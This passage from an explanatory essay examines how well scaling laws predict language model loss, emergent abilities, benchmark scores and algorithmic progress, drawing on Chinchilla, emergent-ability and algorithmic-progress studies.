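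Hoffmann and colleagues traced part of the mistake to the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers lower it gradually so that the model settles. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule for every model and took the loss of shorter runs from partway through longer ones, when the learning rate was still high. Those losses were higher than they would have been if the schedule had been set to end there. Small budgets therefore seemed to need more tokens than they did, so the number of tokens needed appeared to grow slowly as budgets rose.

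This explanation is not settled. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) attributes much of the discrepancy to Kaplan and colleagues' decision to leave embedding parameters, which turn tokens into lists of numbers, out of their parameter counts. Embeddings make up a much larger share of a small model than of a large one, so leaving them out distorts a trend measured on small models. The Chinchilla formula gives roughly Kaplan's result if one leaves out the embeddings and uses the same small model sizes.

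Whatever its cause, the error matters to the argument about surprise because it shows that loss can fall predictably even under the wrong allocation. Kaplan and colleagues had smooth curves over many powers of ten, but developers who followed them misallocated large budgets for two years. A smooth trend shows only that one training recipe scales predictably, and another may do better with the same compute.

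### The refit

The Chinchilla paper estimated the best allocation in three ways, and two of them agreed with the 20 tokens per parameter that DeepMind used for Chinchilla. But the published constants in the formula imply about 70 tokens per parameter. To find out why, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the training runs from a figure in the Chinchilla paper, because they did not have DeepMind's data. They read each model's loss from the colour of its dot.

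Besiroglu and colleagues found two faults in DeepMind's paper. It had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which overstates the data term by around 13 percent for a dataset of 100 billion tokens. DeepMind's fitting program had also stopped before it reached the best fit, as one of the paper's lead authors later confirmed. The early stop explained why the paper's reported margins of error were so narrow. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that margins that narrow would require about 600,000 training runs, but DeepMind had probably done fewer than 500.

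Their own fit to the reconstructed data was:

L(N, D) = 1.817 + 482.0/N^0.348 + 2085.4/D^0.366

The refit implies about 20 tokens per parameter, so it supports Chinchilla's design while replacing the constants. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also found the recommended allocation robust. The table compares the losses predicted by the two sets of constants, including those for a hypothetical model with the size and data of Llama 3.1-405B. The real Llama trained on different text, so its measured loss would not be comparable.

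| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Loss, original constants | Loss, refit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 2.00 | 2.01 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.99 | 2.00 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Llama-sized model | 405 billion | 16 trillion | 1.82 | 1.89 |

The two fits' predicted losses differ by less than 0.01 for GPT-3 and by 0.07 for the Llama-sized model. The refit's floor is about 0.13 higher (1.82 instead of 1.69), but its data term for the Llama-sized model is about 0.05 lower, which partly offsets this. With the original constants, the Llama-sized model's predicted loss is about equal to the refit's floor, which no model could reach if the refit is right.

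*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the rule of twenty tokens per parameter minimises loss only for a fixed training budget. Smaller models cost less to run, so developers now train them on far more data than the rule recommends. Qwen3-235B-A22B, for instance, was trained on about 150 tokens for each of its 235 billion parameters.

### Predicting the loss of larger models

According to *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI used this method to predict GPT-4's final loss accurately. It trained smaller models in the same way, using at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and fitted a power law with a floor to their losses. It made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training run began, without using any partial results from that run. OpenAI measured the loss on its own internal code, which it had kept out of the training data.

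This is the kind of conditional forecast that step 4 requires. But OpenAI reported its success after the event, and a developer whose prediction had failed might not have published it.

An open project called Marin reduced that problem in 2026 by registering its forecast in advance. According to the description of marin-community's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, one of the project's models, the team predicted the final loss of its largest run to within 0.2 percent, using models trained with at least 300 times less compute. That run trained a 25-billion-parameter model on 600 billion tokens with about 1e23 FLOP, roughly a third of what GPT-3 used. The result is self-reported, but the team has released the models and the data behind its figures, so others can check it.

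Even when a forecast from small models proves accurate, the same data may have fit other forecasts equally well. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published sets of training runs, fitted the Chinchilla formula to each by the standard method, and searched for other constants that matched the data at least as well. When they extended the curves to 300 times the largest compute in the data, the most pessimistic curve required 14 to 146 times as much compute as the most optimistic one to reach the same loss, depending on the dataset.

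Part of that spread arises because the standard fitting method often misses the best fit, but better fitting doesn't remove all of it. On artificial data, Mlodozeniec and Frei found two curves whose errors were both within 1 percent of the best possible, but whose estimates of the necessary compute differed by a factor of 75. The choice of formula also matters. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a different way of combining size and data, and its formula extrapolated more accurately than Chinchilla's on a large set of training runs.

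The Marin forecast and these results are compatible. A team that designs its runs carefully and chooses a suitable curve can predict a much larger model's loss very closely, but it can't know beforehand, from the fit to the small models, that it has chosen the right curve. The margin of error around an extrapolated loss should therefore be wider than the smoothness of the curve suggests.

### Diminishing returns

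The same curves that make loss predictable also show how expensive it is to reduce. The philosopher Toby Ord makes this argument in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025). In Kaplan and colleagues' results, loss falls with compute to the power of 0.05. Halving it therefore takes:

2^(1/0.05) = 2^20 ≈ 1 million times the compute

Ord restates this in terms of accuracy, which he defines as one divided by the loss. The compute required grows as the 20th power of accuracy, the data as the 11th and the number of parameters as the 13th. Computer scientists rarely consider a problem tractable if the resources it requires grow so steeply. In his view, the scaling laws are evidence of "poor but predictable scaling", and better algorithms have so far reduced the resources needed to reach each level of accuracy without making them grow less steeply as accuracy rises.

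Ord's arithmetic is right, but the million-fold figure depends on measuring error from zero. If the loss on text has a floor near 1.7 or 1.8, no amount of compute could halve a loss of 2.00. A more sensible measure is the compute needed to halve the error above the floor. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) compares published exponents and finds values of about 0.05 in nearly all studies that leave out the floor. With the Chinchilla formula's floor included, the exponent for the remaining error is about 0.154, so halving it still takes around 90 times the compute. GPT-4 used about 70 times as much compute as GPT-3, and an increase of that size would not quite halve the remaining error if the recipe stayed the same.

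Small falls in loss can also matter more than they appear. Loss is logarithmic, like Elo, and averaged per token, so differences accumulate over a passage. With the original constants, the formula puts Chinchilla's loss 0.057 below Gopher's, which makes Chinchilla nearly 300 times more likely to produce the actual text of a 100-token passage. The refit roughly halves the gap and lowers the ratio to about 13. Neither ratio measures usefulness, but Chinchilla also scored 67.6 percent on MMLU, compared with 60.0 percent for Gopher, which used the same training compute.

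Ord accepts that practical value may grow much faster than accuracy. He says people such as Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei, who were at OpenAI when it began scaling up, were impressed because there was so much room to spend more. A large company could afford even a model that was thousands of times more expensive, and it might be worth the cost if it could do a large share of human work. Loss curves can't show whether a model could do that, but they do show that steady improvement in loss has depended on exponential growth in inputs, so the argument relies heavily on premise 1.

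### What holds of premise 2

Premise 2 holds for loss, as long as the recipe and the kind of data stay fixed. Developers have predicted the loss of models trained with hundreds or thousands of times more compute than the ones they measured. Someone who knew the recipe, the size of the model and the number of tokens would rarely have been surprised by the loss. Predicting a model's abilities from its loss is a separate problem.

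A fixed recipe can include settings that change with model size. Larger models need different learning rates, for example, and Marin's recipe has rules for adjusting them. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) suggests that a predictable trend in loss is a sign that the settings are close to their best at each size. The smooth trend is therefore partly the result of engineers choosing good settings for each model.

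The best balance between parameters and tokens can also depend on the data. Hoffmann and colleagues repeated part of their analysis on web text and on computer code and found nearly the same balance. Another replication, which Besiroglu and colleagues cite, found that the best balance shifts towards larger models when the data is of higher quality. The formula also assumes that the model is trained on each token about once, so it doesn't cover GPT-2, which made about nineteen passes over the same text. A larger model is always better in the formula, so it doesn't account for overfitting, in which a large model learns the quirks of a small dataset and gets worse at predicting new text.

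The formula also doesn't explain why its exponents have the values they do. Hoffmann and colleagues had theoretical reasons to expect values near 0.5, based partly on much simpler networks, but measured 0.34 and 0.28. Hestness and colleagues had already described their exponents as "yet to be explained by theoretical work". According to *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning* (2021), theorists later explained why error follows a power law, but not the level at which it stops falling. Without a theory that covers both, the exponents may not stay the same far beyond the measured range.

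The formula has no term for the architecture, the training method or the quality of the text, because researchers choose these before fitting it and the constants already reflect them. The formula can't show that a transformer was worth trying, and Kaplan's curves didn't show that a different balance of size and data would do better. When researchers change any of these choices, they have to train a new series of small models to find the new constants.

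## Why a predicted error does not say which abilities appear

Scaling laws predict loss from compute and data, but people care about whether a model can translate, do arithmetic or repair software. Premise 2 therefore needs a second step, from loss to abilities, which is much less reliable than the first.

One reason is that loss is an average over every token in a text, and few tokens depend on any particular ability. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, his 2020 essay on GPT-3, Gwern Branwen gives the example of a sentence about someone called Janelle, who ate some ice cream because she likes sweet things. A model that doesn't know which pronoun goes with the name has to guess between "he" and "she". The guess costs it one bit, the information in a single yes-or-no answer. The full sentence has 73 characters, so the cost per character is:

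1 / 73 ≈ 0.014 bits

Any reader would notice a wrong pronoun, but it hardly changes the average loss. Rarer mistakes, such as describing someone in a story as dead ten sentences after calling them alive, change it even less. Gwern estimates that these add less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per character of text. Two models can therefore have almost the same loss and different abilities. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites work by Liu and colleagues that found large differences in task performance between models with nearly identical loss.

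### GPT-3 and learning from the prompt

GPT-3 is the best-known case of a predictable loss and an unexpected ability. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced it, reported that the loss followed Kaplan and colleagues' power law for another two orders of magnitude of compute, with only small deviations.

The unexpected ability was learning a task from examples in the prompt, the text that a user gives the model. If a user typed a few English words with their French translations, then one English word alone, GPT-3 would often supply the missing translation. Researchers call this few-shot prompting or in-context learning, and it differs from training because the model's parameters do not change. Gwern contrasts GPT-3 with GPT-2, which was 117 times smaller and had learned common tasks such as summarizing but could not pick up new ones from a few examples.

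Gwern knew of nobody who had predicted, with numbers, that this would happen at the model size where it did. He had suspected that returns were already diminishing and that models beyond about 100 billion parameters would be hard to justify. He also thought the standard language benchmarks had largely missed the change, since their scores would not lead a reader to expect what GPT-3 could write.

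Few researchers had published a forecast of whether the ability would appear, so we can't say that they thought it unlikely. But step 4 requires more than an absence of wrong forecasts, and in 2020 there was no known way to work out from the loss when a model would start learning from its prompt.

Two years after the GPT-3 paper came out in May 2020, Gwern recalled in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that it had met with little publicity and much scoffing. Critics called the paper disappointing because the model was more than 100 times larger than GPT-2 but had only moderately better benchmark scores. Half a year later, many people had seen what the model could do and the paper had won a best-paper award. Researchers then began to say that they had predicted it all along and that anyone could have extrapolated the trend. By 2022, people were complaining that scaling up was boringly obvious.

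Gwern advocates scaling and mocks his opponents without counting them, so his account is not a reliable survey of opinion. Still, the change he describes looks like hindsight bias. Extrapolation would have predicted GPT-3's loss, but not its ability to learn from examples.

It also wasn't clear how much GPT-3 learned from the examples in its prompt. *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* (2021) found that a well-written prompt with no examples could work much better than one with examples. It suggested that in these cases the examples help the model locate a task it already learned in pretraining. If so, a low score may only mean that nobody has found the right prompt. As Gwern puts it, sampling from a model can prove the presence of knowledge but not its absence. This makes it hard to say when an ability appeared, even after the fact.

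### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of similar cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They call an ability emergent "if it is not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". As compute grows, scores on tests of such an ability stay near random guessing and then rise well above it. Extending the flat part of the trend does not predict the rise. The table shows the scale at which some of these abilities first appeared.

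| Ability | Model | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3e22 |
| Adding and subtracting four- and five-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1e23 |
| Solving math word problems better by writing out the steps first | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.3e23 |
| Answering questions that invite common misconceptions | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0e23 |
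| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5e24 |

The last row shows how hard these thresholds are to foresee. Even the largest version of GPT-3 did no better than chance on this test, called Word in Context. GPT-3's developers suggested that the design might be at fault and proposed training a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM kept the one-directional design, used about eight times as much compute as GPT-3, and beat chance. This supports the view that scale drives progress, but even with all of GPT-3's scores, its developers could not tell that more scale would be enough.

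The threshold for a task can differ between models. LaMDA, another Google model, needed over four times as much compute as GPT-3 before it could do three-digit arithmetic. Wei and colleagues expected that better training data could lower a threshold. They had scores for only a few sizes of each model. The two largest versions of GPT-3 differ more than thirteenfold in compute, so even a gradual improvement between them would look like a jump.

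### All-or-nothing scoring

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that these abilities seem to appear suddenly because of how researchers score them. An exact-match test gives no credit for a sum with one wrong digit, so a nearly correct answer scores the same as a random one. According to Quanta Magazine, when the three researchers scored addition problems with metrics that give partial credit, they found that the number of correct digits rose gradually with model size.

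Some arithmetic shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose a task has ten steps, the model gets each one right with probability p, and a mistake in one step doesn't affect the others. The probability of getting all ten right is p^10. If p rises from 0.7 to 0.95, the score rises from about 3 percent to about 60 percent:

0.7^10 ≈ 0.028

0.95^10 ≈ 0.599

| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of getting all ten right |
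|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 95% | 59.9% |
| 99% | 90.4% |

Improving each step from 50 to 70 percent adds less than 3 points to the overall score, while improving it from 70 to 95 percent adds 57. Someone who saw only the overall score would think the model had made no progress and then suddenly improved.

*Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025) tested 19 models on problems that require several steps of reasoning in Korean. Scores were near zero for models trained with less than about 2e25 FLOP and rose sharply above that. A trend fitted to all but the top five models accurately predicted how well the larger models did at every intermediate step, but not at the last. In one set of problems, the last step was only a simple division, which models can usually do. The prediction probably failed at the last step because errors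 from earlier steps had accumulated.

The scoring argument explains some jumps, but the jumps still matter. Steady improvement in each step can produce a real and sudden improvement in usefulness. Someone who needs all ten steps gets little from a model that usually completes seven. If the steps are parts of a program that has to run, a 3 percent success rate is close to useless, while a 60 percent rate could save a lot of work.

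The argument helps forecasters, because p may follow a trend even while the overall score stays near zero. But they have to know which steps the task involves and measure them. A small error in p also produces a larger error in the predicted score. A forecaster who expects p to reach 0.90 when it reaches 0.95 will predict a score of 35 percent instead of 60 percent.

Scoring doesn't explain every case, either. Wei and colleagues had already judged this explanation incomplete, because some of their examples were classification tasks, which don't require getting a chain of steps right. They also measured loss on six of the tasks. Loss improved steadily in small models whose scores were still close to chance, but they couldn't use this to predict when the scores would start to rise.

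*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested the scoring explanation more directly on MMLU and a similar Chinese exam benchmark. It replaced right-or-wrong scoring with two continuous measures, the probability that the model gave to the correct answer and the squared error of its probabilities. Both still improved abruptly once pretraining loss fell below a certain level. This result is evidence both for and against premise 2, because it ties the abilities to a particular loss, but researchers found that loss only by training models past it.

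Chance may also affect which abilities appear. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models that had the same data and settings but different random seeds, which determine chance elements of training such as the starting parameters. As the models got larger, some seeds produced a sudden jump in performance and others a steady rise. The probability that a model learns a skill may therefore change smoothly with size even though each model either learns it or doesn't. A developer who can afford only one large training run sees only one of the possible outcomes. Because repeating large runs costs too much, the experiments used toy models and language models that had been partly reset, so we don't know how much chance matters for the largest systems.

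### Predicting benchmark scores

Even a simple multiple-choice score is harder to predict than loss. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) looked for the point where predictability breaks down. They measured how closely the result on each question tracked training compute, across five model families and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks.

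A model's score on a multiple-choice question depends on the probabilities it gives to the correct answer and to the wrong ones. Suppose a small model gives the correct answer a probability of 4 percent and the most likely wrong answer 3 percent, with the rest going to text that isn't among the options. It gets the question right. A larger model might give the correct answer 8 percent and that wrong answer 9 percent. The larger model is better at predicting the correct text, but it gets the question wrong.

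On a set of difficult school science questions, the logarithm of the correct answer's probability had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90 percent of questions. That fell to about 40 percent when the researchers counted only the probabilities of the available options. Scoring each answer as right or wrong weakened the relationship further. Giving partial credit with a continuous score did not restore it, because the wrong answers still affected the result. This is a different problem from the ten-step one.

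Averaging over many questions removes some of this noise, but not enough to make most benchmarks predictable. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) checked whether scores on 46 tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues improved along a smooth, predictable curve as loss fell. Scores on only 18 tasks (39 percent) did. On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, rose and fell, were too noisy, showed no trend, or stayed flat before a sudden improvement.

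Lourie and colleagues also compared ten tasks that appeared in two studies, and three had noticeably different trends. On a test of common-sense questions, scores rose and fell in one study but followed a clean curve in the other, which used more answer choices. The text used to measure loss mattered too. Models trained on one collection of web text looked better than models trained on another when the researchers measured loss on ordinary web pages, but worse when they measured it on computer code.

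The 61 percent failure rate shouldn't be applied directly to today's largest models. It comes from one set of experiments, and Lourie and colleagues warn that the two studies they used may share biases. The largest model in one of those studies had only a billion parameters. If that study's models showed no trend on a test, their losses may have covered too narrow a range to reveal one. Lourie and colleagues explain one of the three mismatches this way.

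Other researchers have had more success predicting accuracy. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites work by Krajewski and colleagues in which, under controlled conditions, accuracy often followed a simple power law in training compute and could be extrapolated reliably. But developers of real systems also do post-training, which can shift scores substantially without changing pretraining compute. Predictions based only on pretraining compute will miss those gains.

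Predicting scores, like predicting loss, works if the recipe stays the same, but scores depend on more details and more often fail to follow a trend. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reviews the methods and concludes that reliable prediction remains a challenge. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* notes that earlier scaling methods had not been tried on the hard reasoning benchmarks that people now argue about, such as graduate-level science and olympiad programming, so there is little evidence either way on whether those scores can be predicted.

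### Smooth indexes and abrupt tests

Progress looks much steadier when many tests are combined. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, for example, summarizes a model's results on many benchmarks in a single number. The best model scored 125.8 in March 2023 (GPT-4), 150 in August 2025 (GPT-5) and 167 in September 2026 (OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra). Using data up to December 2025, Epoch AI estimated in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score had risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024. A later estimate, with data up to September 2026, was 14 points a year. Extending the 15-point trend from GPT-5 gives about 166 for September 2026, one point below the actual score.

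METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model has a 50 percent chance of completing. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 60 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5 had one of 320 minutes, and horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 percent. METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so it can't compare the newest systems precisely.

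The ten-step arithmetic suggests one way horizons could grow so fast. If a model gets each step right 95 percent of the time, it has an even chance of completing a task of about 13.5 steps. At 97.5 percent, it has an even chance of completing one of about 27 steps. Halving the error rate doubles the length of task the model can complete, so repeated halving would make the horizon grow exponentially. This is only a rough picture, because real tasks don't consist of equally hard, independent steps, and models can sometimes notice and correct their mistakes.

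Scores on individual tests can rise much more abruptly. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, consists of simple games without instructions, so players must work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported a best AI score of 0.37 percent at launch, which ARC Prize later revised to 0.50 percent. Less than six months after the launch, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on the standard test set-up and 99.9 percent on one that preserves more of the model's earlier reasoning, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

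Some of this jump comes from the scoring. The score for each level is the number of actions a person needed divided by the number the model needed, squared and capped at 100 percent. A model that needs ten times as many actions as the person scores 1 percent, one that needs twice as many scores 25 percent, and one that needs 1.25 times as many scores 64 percent. Improvements in efficiency therefore add little to the score at first and a lot later. But the models also solved games that no earlier model had solved. Claude Opus 5 solved five of these in July, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

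Training aimed at this kind of puzzle may also have helped. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public and hasn't explained the gain. The Decoder compares the gain with results on Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games, where Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8. It did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. This suggests that a jump on one test can exaggerate the change in general ability, though it doesn't prove that Anthropic trained for the benchmark.

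The index can rise steadily even when scores on individual tests jump abruptly. For example, models might score zero on each of ten tests until some month, when the score jumps to 100 percent and stays there. If a different test jumps each month, the average of the ten rises by 10 points a month. The average would jump only if several tests jumped in the same month.

Epoch AI's index is more sophisticated than an average. It gives each benchmark a difficulty on the same scale as the models and assumes that scores follow an S-shaped curve as models approach and pass that difficulty. Take an invented test with a difficulty of 160:

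score = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.46 × (index − 160)))

A model with an index of 150 scores 1 percent on this test, one at 155 scores 9 percent, one at 160 scores 50 percent, and one at 165 scores 91 percent. When the best model's index rises at its usual rate of 15 points a year, the top score goes from 9 to 91 percent in eight months.

These trends are weaker evidence for step 4 than they look, because they plot progress against time. Better methods, post-training and extra compute for answering all raise the scores, so we can't tell from a steady yearly rise how much of it was predictable from training compute and data. We also can't use the index to estimate how hard a new test is until some models score noticeably above zero on it.

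The record scores on ARC-AGI-3 illustrate this last problem. After the launch they rose from 0.50 percent to 1.5, 7.8, 30.2 and then 62.7 percent, each between two and about five times the one before. When GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8 percent, Alberto's newsletter post *OpenAI GPT-5.6* observed that if the trend continued, models would be close to a perfect score by the end of the year. That now looks like a good forecast, but in March there was no trend to extend. A forecaster could have predicted Epoch AI's index for September quite accurately and still had little idea whether the best model would score 1 percent or 60 percent on ARC-AGI-3.

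## How much of the progress came from better methods

A scaling law holds for one recipe, but developers have changed the recipe many times since AlexNet. They replaced recurrent networks with transformers, found better training settings and collected better text. If these changes caused most of the progress, someone who knew only the amounts of compute and data would have expected much less, and step 4 would fail. If they contributed little, premise 2 needs almost no change.

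### Compute-equivalent gain

Researchers usually measure a better method by how much compute it saves. According to Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, an earlier study by Hernandez and Brown found that matching AlexNet's accuracy took 44 times less compute in 2019 than in 2012. AlexNet used 4.7e17 FLOP, so the newer methods needed only:

4.7e17 / 44 ≈ 1.1e16 FLOP

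The factor of 44 is the compute-equivalent gain of the newer methods. A developer who used them in 2019 with ten times AlexNet's training compute therefore had 440 times AlexNet's effective compute (10 × 44). Researchers call the fall in the compute needed "algorithmic progress", although better training data also contributes to it.

A single number like 44 describes the gain at one level of performance, and the gain may be different at another. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines the gain as a function of compute. Suppose an old method needs 1,000 units of compute to reach a certain score and a new one needs 100, a gain of 10. To reach a higher score, the old method needs 1,000,000 units and the new one 10,000, so the gain is now 100, even though neither method has changed. This improvement is scale-dependent, whereas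 a scale-independent one would reduce the compute needed by the same factor at every level of performance.

### Estimating the gain from past models

The best way to measure the gain would be to train models with old and new methods at many scales, but large training runs are expensive, so most estimates rely on existing models. The simplest approach is to choose a level of performance and measure how quickly the compute needed to reach it has fallen.

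Estimates of how much progress came from better methods depend heavily on the level of performance measured. For image recognition, *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) found that the compute needed for 60 percent accuracy halved every 7.7 months, while that needed for 88 percent halved about every three weeks. Comparing only a few recent models can give absurd results. According to Epoch AI's newsletter, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training compute. Treating that as a monthly rate would imply a gain of 5^12, or about 244 million times, per year.

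Ho and colleagues instead fitted a statistical model to many language models at once. They collected results for more than 400, mostly from published papers, and had enough information to use about 231 of them. The models date from 2012 to 2023, and their losses come from three standard test sets, two of them drawn from Wikipedia. Ho and colleagues started from the Chinchilla formula and multiplied the number of parameters and the number of tokens by factors that grow over time:

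L = A/(N × g)^α + B/(D × h)^β

Here g and h measure how efficiently a given year's methods use parameters and data. If h doubles, a dataset is as useful as one twice the size was with earlier methods. Compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, so the gain in effective compute is g × h. Ho and colleagues assumed that each factor grows at a constant yearly rate and estimated the rates that best fit the recorded losses. They compared about 90 versions of the formula by how well each predicted the losses of models left out of the fit. Their preferred version omits the floor, E, because they could not estimate it reliably from their data.

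They found that the compute needed for a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. Compounded from 2014 to 2023, that is a gain of about 22,000. Training compute itself grew about a million-fold over the same years, so effective compute grew about 22-billion-fold. Measured in powers of ten, methods contributed 4.3 of the 10.3, or a little over two fifths. (Gundlach and colleagues restate the comparison as covering 2012 to 2023, with seven powers of ten from compute, but the figures here are the original ones.)

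The 22,000-fold gain is extrapolated by assuming that the yearly rate held for nine years and that the gains apply at every scale. Ho and colleagues point out that no pair of models in their dataset shows a gain that large, or even a 10,000-fold one. They also tried versions of the formula in which better methods make the curve steeper, and some fitted nearly as well as their preferred version. We therefore can't tell from the historical record whether the gain was the same at every scale or grew with compute.

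### Dividing the credit

Effective compute measures inputs. Working out how much each input improved results takes another step, because compute and methods interact. In the invented example below, a new method and more compute both raise a score.

| | Low compute | High compute |
|---|---|---|
| Old method | 0 | 4 |
| New method | 1 | 9 |

The field moves from the old method with low compute to the new method with high compute, and gains 9 points. If we add the compute first, it contributes 4 points and the method then contributes 5. If we add the method first, it contributes 1 point and the compute then contributes 8. The Shapley value, a technique from game theory, averages over the possible orders:

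compute: (4 + 8) / 2 = 6 points

method: (5 + 1) / 2 = 3 points

So compute gets two thirds of the credit under the Shapley value. But compute alone would have produced 4 points, less than half of the total, and the method alone would have produced 1. The other 4 points require both, and the Shapley value divides them equally. That is a reasonable convention, but compute's share is not an estimate of how much progress would have happened without the new method.

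Ho and colleagues used Shapley values to estimate how much each factor contributed to the improvement from one model to another. In this table, the first column of percentages combines their figures for larger models and larger datasets, and the second combines those for more efficient use of parameters and data.

| Comparison | Larger models and datasets | Better methods |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network (2012) to LSTM (2016) | 59% | 41% |
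| Recurrent network (2012) to transformer (2018) | 67% | 33% |
| Recurrent network (2012) to GPT-3 | 81% | 19% |
| LSTM (2016) to GPT-3 | 89% | 11% |
| Transformer (2018) to GPT-3 | 93% | 7% |
| Transformer (2018) to Gopher | 87% | 13% |

On these figures, scale explains most of the improvement, and its share is larger in the later comparisons. Ho and colleagues think this is probably because spending on compute grew faster than methods improved. They doubt that innovation slowed, since their estimated rate of progress did not fall after 2018. The split is more even in image recognition, where Erdil and Besiroglu attributed 25 to 70 percent of the gains to algorithms.

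The table supports premise 2, but less strongly than it seems to, because the shares depend on the formula. When Ho and colleagues estimated the gain from the transformer, they assumed that it reduces the error by the same fraction at every scale. In a power law, this means that it reduces the compute needed by a nearly constant factor. They estimated a gain of 6.6 for a model trained with 1e22 FLOP and 7.2 for one trained with 1e25. The uncertainty is wide, from about 3 to 46 for the larger model, but they could not have found a gain that rises steeply with scale using this formula.

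### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach and colleagues tested this by training models themselves. They began with ablations, which involve replacing one part of a modern system with its older equivalent and measuring how much more compute the system then needs. They used a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

Most of the parts made little difference. A newer activation function, the rule each unit applies to its weighted sum, improved efficiency by a factor of 1.17, and a newer way of encoding each token's position in the text improved it by a factor of 1.44. The schedule for lowering the learning rate changed efficiency by less than 5 percent. The largest gains came from the optimizer, which updates the parameters (1.67), and from where and how the network rescales its internal values (1.87).

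Multiplying such gains together overstates their combined effect. If the individual gains multiplied, going from an LSTM to the modern transformer would have given a 21.7-fold gain, but the measured gain was 7.9-fold. For the changes made since the original transformer, the predicted gain was 3.55-fold and the measured gain was 1.33-fold. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The engine may do worse there than in a Model T because the other parts no longer suit it, so the test exaggerates the modern engine's contribution.

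Gundlach and colleagues could explain a gain of less than 100-fold at this scale, even after adding generous published estimates for the improvements they could not test, including better data. The 22,000-fold gain in the earlier study is about 290 times as large as the gain they could explain.

To look for the rest, they trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes and fitted a power law to each. The error above the floor fell with compute to the power of 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the transformer. The difference looks small, but it compounds. To bring the error down from 3.4 to 2.5, each needs this much more compute:

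LSTM: (3.4 / 2.5)^(1/0.067) ≈ 98 times

transformer: (3.4 / 2.5)^(1/0.093) ≈ 27 times

The transformer's advantage therefore grows by a factor of 98/27, or about 3.6, between those two levels. This is consistent with Gundlach and colleagues, who report an advantage of 7.9 at the first level and 29 at the second. They estimate an advantage of about 77 at the compute levels typical of 2017. Later changes to the transformer barely affected the slope, since a version with the older parts had an exponent of 0.089.

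Switching from Kaplan's allocation rule to Chinchilla's also helps more at larger scales. The two rules lead to similar models within the range that Kaplan and colleagues tested, but to increasingly different ones above it. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from switching using the Chinchilla formula rather than measuring it, and assumed that developers followed Kaplan's rule before adopting Chinchilla's.

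They then extended all the trends to 1.3e22 FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023. Because the gains multiply, it is fairest to compare their logarithms.

| Source of the gain | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of the logarithmic gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan's to Chinchilla's allocation | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 100% |

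The two scale-dependent changes make up 88 percent of the total. Most of the rest is an assumed twofold gain from mixture-of-experts designs, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The total is 6.5 times smaller than 22,000, and Gundlach and colleagues suggest that data selection, other innovations or errors in their slopes could account for the difference. But at a fixed budget of 1e16 FLOP, they estimate that all the improvements together gave only about a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold improvement in hardware that Moore's law would give in ten years.

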